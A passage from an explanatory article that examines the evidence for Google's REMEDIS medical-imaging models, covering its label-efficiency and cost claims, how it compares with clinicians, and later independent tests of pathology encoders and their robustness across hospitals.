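On skin images, the baselines lost accuracy in some groups, and REMEDIS's accuracy varied less between groups. On mammograms, REMEDIS improved results in every group except a couple of the breast-density categories. The researchers describe the skin analysis as exploratory, and some groups are small. The densest category in the American mammogram data has only 71 cases, which would include six or seven cancers if the rate were about 9%, as it was in the American data overall.

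The preprint's evidence on fairness in dermatology covers only age and sex, while the MICLe paper breaks down its skin results by skin type.

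## Does REMEDIS need as few labels as claimed, and what have later tests found?

Azizi and colleagues retrained their models on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of each new site's labelled training images. They then estimated how many of those labels REMEDIS needed to match a baseline retrained on all of them. The abstract of the journal version, *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging*, gives a range of 1% to 33%. In Google's blog post, Azizi and Culp describe this as a "3–100x" reduction.

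### Where the range comes from

The preprint gives separate estimates for the two baselines:

| Task | Labels needed to match strong baseline | Labels needed to match standard baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 33.2% | 30.7% |
| Macular edema | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Chest X-ray | 16.8% | 5.9% |
| Metastases | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Survival | 14.1% | 3.7% |
| Mammography | 8.7% | 1.4% |

REMEDIS needed 3 to 18 times fewer labels than the strong baseline. The published figure of 1% comes from mammography, where REMEDIS needed 1.4% of the labels used by the standard baseline, or about 71 times fewer. The claim of 100 times fewer comes from rounding 1.4% down to 1%. The journal abstract compares REMEDIS with "supervised models", which covers both baselines, but the preprint's abstract and the blog post apply the full range to strong baselines.

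The 1.4% estimate is also weak evidence of learning from few labels. REMEDIS had an AUC of 0.725 on the Chicago mammograms before any retraining, and the standard baseline reached 0.727 with all 17,178 labelled training cases, so REMEDIS had to gain only 0.002 to match it. The 95% interval for the 1.4% estimate runs from 0% to 4.9%.

The preprint's tables have no results between 0% and 10% of the labels, so three of the six figures for the strong baseline must be interpolations. Drawing straight lines between the measured points reproduces all six to within two percentage points. Accuracy usually rises fastest with the first few labels, so the true requirement could be lower than these estimates.

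However, the comparison overstates how many labels the strong baseline needed in two tasks, because the baseline did about as well with half the labels as with all of them. Its AUC was 0.904 with half and 0.905 with all on metastases, and 0.757 with half and 0.755 with all on macular edema. Counting only half the labels for the baseline would reduce REMEDIS's advantage from about 18-fold to 9-fold on metastases and from about 14-fold to 7-fold on macular edema.

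REMEDIS kept improving with more labels. On macular edema, its AUC rose from 0.765 with 10% of the labels to 0.816 with all of them. A hospital that stopped at 7% would match the baseline's accuracy but miss most of the improvement REMEDIS could provide.

### Labels left out of the count

The percentages count only training images. Azizi and colleagues also used a separate labelled validation set from each new site to choose the models' settings, such as the learning rate. They used the same set to decide whether retraining should start from the pretrained encoder or from the model already fine-tuned at the first site. Adding these labels changes the result considerably:

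| Task | Training labels used by REMEDIS | Validation labels | Share of training labels | Share of training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 5,744 | 4,339 | 33% | 47% |
| Macular edema | 182 | 643 | 7% | 26% |
| Chest X-ray | 4,700 | 17,723 | 17% | 49% |
| Metastases | 147 | 1,295 | 6% | 37% |
| Survival | 57 | 101 | 14% | 31% |
| Mammography | 1,489 | 11,551 | 9% | 45% |

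By this count, REMEDIS used between a quarter and a half as many labels as the strong baseline. The preprint's text gives a different split for mammography, which would make the last figure about 27%.

The models trained on few labels also benefited from the full labelled set. To save computing, the team searched for good settings only with all the training labels, then reused those settings for the smaller fractions. A hospital with only 182 labelled retinal photographs would not have enough labels to run that search.

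The last column isn't necessarily the true requirement either. The baseline used the same validation images, so they don't explain why REMEDIS did better, and the number of training labels saved is the same whether or not those images are counted. A smaller validation set might also be enough. The X-ray validation set has 17,723 images, almost nine times as many as the test set, and the study gives no evidence that choosing a learning rate takes that many. Azizi and colleagues add that tuning the settings for each fraction could give better results than they report.

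But a hospital would need some labelled images for validation. The team found it essential to stop training early when data were scarce, and a developer needs held-out labelled images to judge when to stop. The hospital would also need labelled test cases to check the finished model before using it on patients, and REMEDIS doesn't reduce the number of test cases needed.

### The $1 million estimate

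Azizi and colleagues value the saved labels at more than $1 million and 5,000 hours of clinicians' time. For each task, they multiplied the number of images that no longer needed labels by the time a clinician needs per image and by an hourly wage, mostly taken from salary.com. A dermatologist who earns $172 an hour and spends a minute on each case costs $2.86 a case, so labeling 11,578 fewer skin cases saves about $33,000.

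The $1 million is the total for all six tasks. The largest saving for a single task is $385,000, for metastases. The preprint also gives the example of a model that costs $1 million to adapt to one new site, but the most expensive dataset in the preprint would cost about $411,000 to label.

In every task except detecting metastases, the labels at the new site came from biopsies, retinal scans, existing radiology reports or patients' outcomes, not from a clinician reading the images for the study. These five tasks account for about $626,000 of the $1.01 million. The survival estimate includes ten minutes of a pathologist's time for each of 3,873 slides, although the slides came from only 402 patients and each patient has one outcome.

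The researchers call their figures approximate and acknowledge that the macular edema cost isn't comparable with the others. They also argue that the total is probably too low, because several clinicians often label the same image. That is a fair point when clinicians do the labelling, but a hospital that takes its labels from existing biopsy results would save much less of their time.

REMEDIS might still save years of data collection. The skin clinics' images cover nine years, and Azizi and colleagues estimate very roughly that the first three might have been enough. However, needing fewer labels doesn't shorten the follow-up for survival labels, which each take five years unless the hospital has old slides with known outcomes.

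The estimate also leaves out computing costs. The researchers call for proper economic studies that include infrastructure and the work of fitting a model into clinical practice.

### Did it reach the accuracy of clinicians?

The preprint has a clinician benchmark for three of the six tasks. The skin scores below are accuracies and the others are AUCs:

| Task | Clinicians (95% interval) | REMEDIS, zero-shot | REMEDIS, all labels |
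|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 0.650 (0.545–0.755) | 0.763 | 0.864 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.869 (0.843–0.894) | 0.798 | 0.835 |
| Survival | 0.684 (0.639–0.716) | 0.712 | 0.798 |

Without retraining, REMEDIS exceeded the top of the clinicians' range for skin and nearly reached it for survival. To reach it for survival, REMEDIS needed about 1% of the labels, while the strong baseline needed 9.9%. For skin, the strong baseline needed only 17 labelled cases, so REMEDIS could save few labels. The skin comparison is also loose, because the benchmark measures how well one dermatologist agreed with a panel of colleagues, while the models were judged against biopsies.

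On X-rays, REMEDIS did not reach the clinicians' range even with all 27,978 training images: its best AUC was 0.835, and the range starts at 0.843. Yet the preprint reports that REMEDIS reached the lower end of the range with 4.2% of the labels, the strong baseline with 9.4% and the standard baseline with 42.7%. Interpolating between each model's measured scores gives an AUC of about 0.808 at all three points, so the team seems to have used a threshold well below the range it published. The same interpolation gives the correct thresholds for skin and survival, so the error appears to affect only X-rays.

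### What outsiders could test

All these results come from stored data, which Azizi and colleagues list as a limitation. They also say that self-supervised learning is difficult for groups without much computing power, and that some tasks may need their own methods. Outsiders can't repeat most of the experiments because agreements with the data's owners prevent sharing. Only the X-ray task uses public medical images throughout.

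Google made independent tests easier in 2023 by releasing REMEDIS models for chest X-rays and pathology, with code, through the medical data repository PhysioNet. According to Azizi and Culp, the company trained these models on public datasets. Developers can fine-tune the whole network and run it on their own computers. Google's earlier chest X-ray tool, released in 2022, provided only fixed representations from a model trained on private images.

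### The pathology encoder against newer ones

The most detailed outside test comes from the developers of a competing encoder, UNI. In *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained UNI without labels on more than 100 million tissue patches from about 100,000 slides. They then froze UNI, REMEDIS and two other encoders, and trained the same kind of classifier on each one's representations.

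The table shows UNI, REMEDIS and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The scores for individual tasks are balanced accuracies, which give each class equal weight.

| Test | ImageNet ResNet-50 | REMEDIS | UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 slide-level tasks | 51.0% | 67.4% | 77.4% |
| Breast cancer metastases | 72.6% | 93.0% | 95.7% |
| Lung cancer subtypes, new source | 85.2% | 85.4% | 88.9% |
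| Kidney cancer subtypes, new sources | 82.4% | 79.0% | 96.3% |

The metastasis result supports REMEDIS, which did far better than the ImageNet network, and UNI's lead over it was not significant (p = 0.247). The subtype results don't support it, because on slides from new sources REMEDIS was no better than the ImageNet network at distinguishing lung cancers and was worse on kidney cancers.

The kidney test also shows that a model can look more robust than it is. REMEDIS scored 97.3% on held-out slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the public archive Google had pretrained it on, but 79.0% on slides from elsewhere. UNI's score rose from 94.7% to 96.3%. Chen, Ding and colleagues attribute such drops to contamination, because the encoder had been pretrained on the TCGA test slides, though without their labels. Contamination can explain REMEDIS's high score on TCGA, but not why it did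 worse than an ImageNet network on the other slides. Google's own pathology tests avoided this problem by using slides from other collections.

UNI also generally did better than the other encoders when the team trained classifiers on the same number of slides, from 1 to 32 per class, so REMEDIS was no longer the best choice for a developer with few labels.

The comparison is not entirely even, because REMEDIS is designed for fine-tuning the whole network and these tests kept the encoder frozen. Some of the test slides also came from a Boston hospital that had supplied slides for UNI's pretraining. UNI outperformed the REMEDIS encoder, but it also learned from unlabelled slides, so its success supports the broader idea behind REMEDIS.

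A second competitor, Prov-GigaPath, had similar results. *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data* reports that it did best on 25 of 26 tasks in a comparison that included REMEDIS. REMEDIS came second at predicting EGFR mutations from TCGA slides, where Prov-GigaPath's AUC was 23.5% higher. REMEDIS had the advantage of pretraining on TCGA, which Prov-GigaPath had not used.

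Newer encoders have since outperformed UNI and Prov-GigaPath on at least one test. *HERO* (2026) compares several encoders, but not REMEDIS, on predicting gene activity from small patches of tissue. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.387 for both UNI and Prov-GigaPath, 0.414 for UNI's successor UNI2, and 0.423 for the best encoder, H-Optimus-1.

### Do pathology encoders learn the hospital?

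Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so a slide's appearance depends on where it was made as well as on the disease it contains. Training an encoder without labels provides no direct signal about which of these matters. SimCLR, for example, trains an encoder to match two altered copies of the same patch, and the encoder may match them by their shared stain unless the alterations change the colour enough to hide it.

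de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this in ten recent encoders. Their study tests the general approach, not REMEDIS itself. They took 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five medical centres and found the 50 patches with the most similar representations to each one. Their robustness index divides the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. If 30 neighbours share the cancer and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75.

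Only the Virchow2 encoder scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's representations identified the medical centre 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83.0%.

An encoder can carry this information without harming a diagnosis if the classifier learns to ignore it. To see whether it caused errors, de Jong and colleagues examined patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer. In Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch, compared with about 20% expected if the centre made no difference. But a nearest-neighbour classifier can't learn to ignore part of a representation, so a fine-tuned model might make fewer of these errors.

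According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later study by Kömen and colleagues tested 20 encoders and found that those trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), though none was fully robust. Correcting both the stain colours and the representations still left a loss of accuracy between centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tries to remove the hospital signal from ten encoders by training them further.

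### Does the recipe work on other medical images?

Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared SimCLR with seven other self-supervised methods on 11 public image datasets, ranging from blood cells to CT scans. They froze each pretrained encoder and trained a simple classifier using 1%, 10% or 100% of the labels. Their experiments are relevant to several of REMEDIS's design choices, although they did not test REMEDIS itself.

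Self-supervised learning beat ordinary supervised training on 7 of the 11 collections when both started from random weights. With SimCLR and a ResNet-50, cutting the labels from 100% to 1% reduced accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on average. Accuracy did not fall on pneumonia X-rays, but it fell by 13.8 points on one set of CT images. Because the effect varies this much, label savings measured on one medical task are a poor guide to the savings on another.

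The results support beginning with everyday photographs, since starting from ImageNet weights improved accuracy, especially when labels were scarce. But weights learned without ImageNet's labels worked about as well as weights learned with them (p = 0.25), so those labels may not matter much. The MICLe study had also started without them.

Bundele and colleagues also pretrained encoders on one collection and tested them on the others. Starting from ImageNet weights helped on every collection, with average relative gains of 1.9% to 13.2%. However, the researchers trained a new classifier on labels from each target collection, which often contained a different kind of image, as when they moved from blood cells to X-rays. The results therefore don't show how a finished model would perform at another hospital, which is the kind of generalisation REMEDIS was meant to provide.

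Combining three collections of abdominal CT images for pretraining improved accuracy, but mixing CT, X-ray and pathology images did not. This supports Google's choice to pretrain a separate REMEDIS encoder for each kind of image. The mixed collection was better for recognising unfamiliar images, though. On that task, SimCLR with a ResNet-50 did better starting from random weights than from ImageNet weights, so starting weights that help a model diagnose can make it worse at recognising unfamiliar images.
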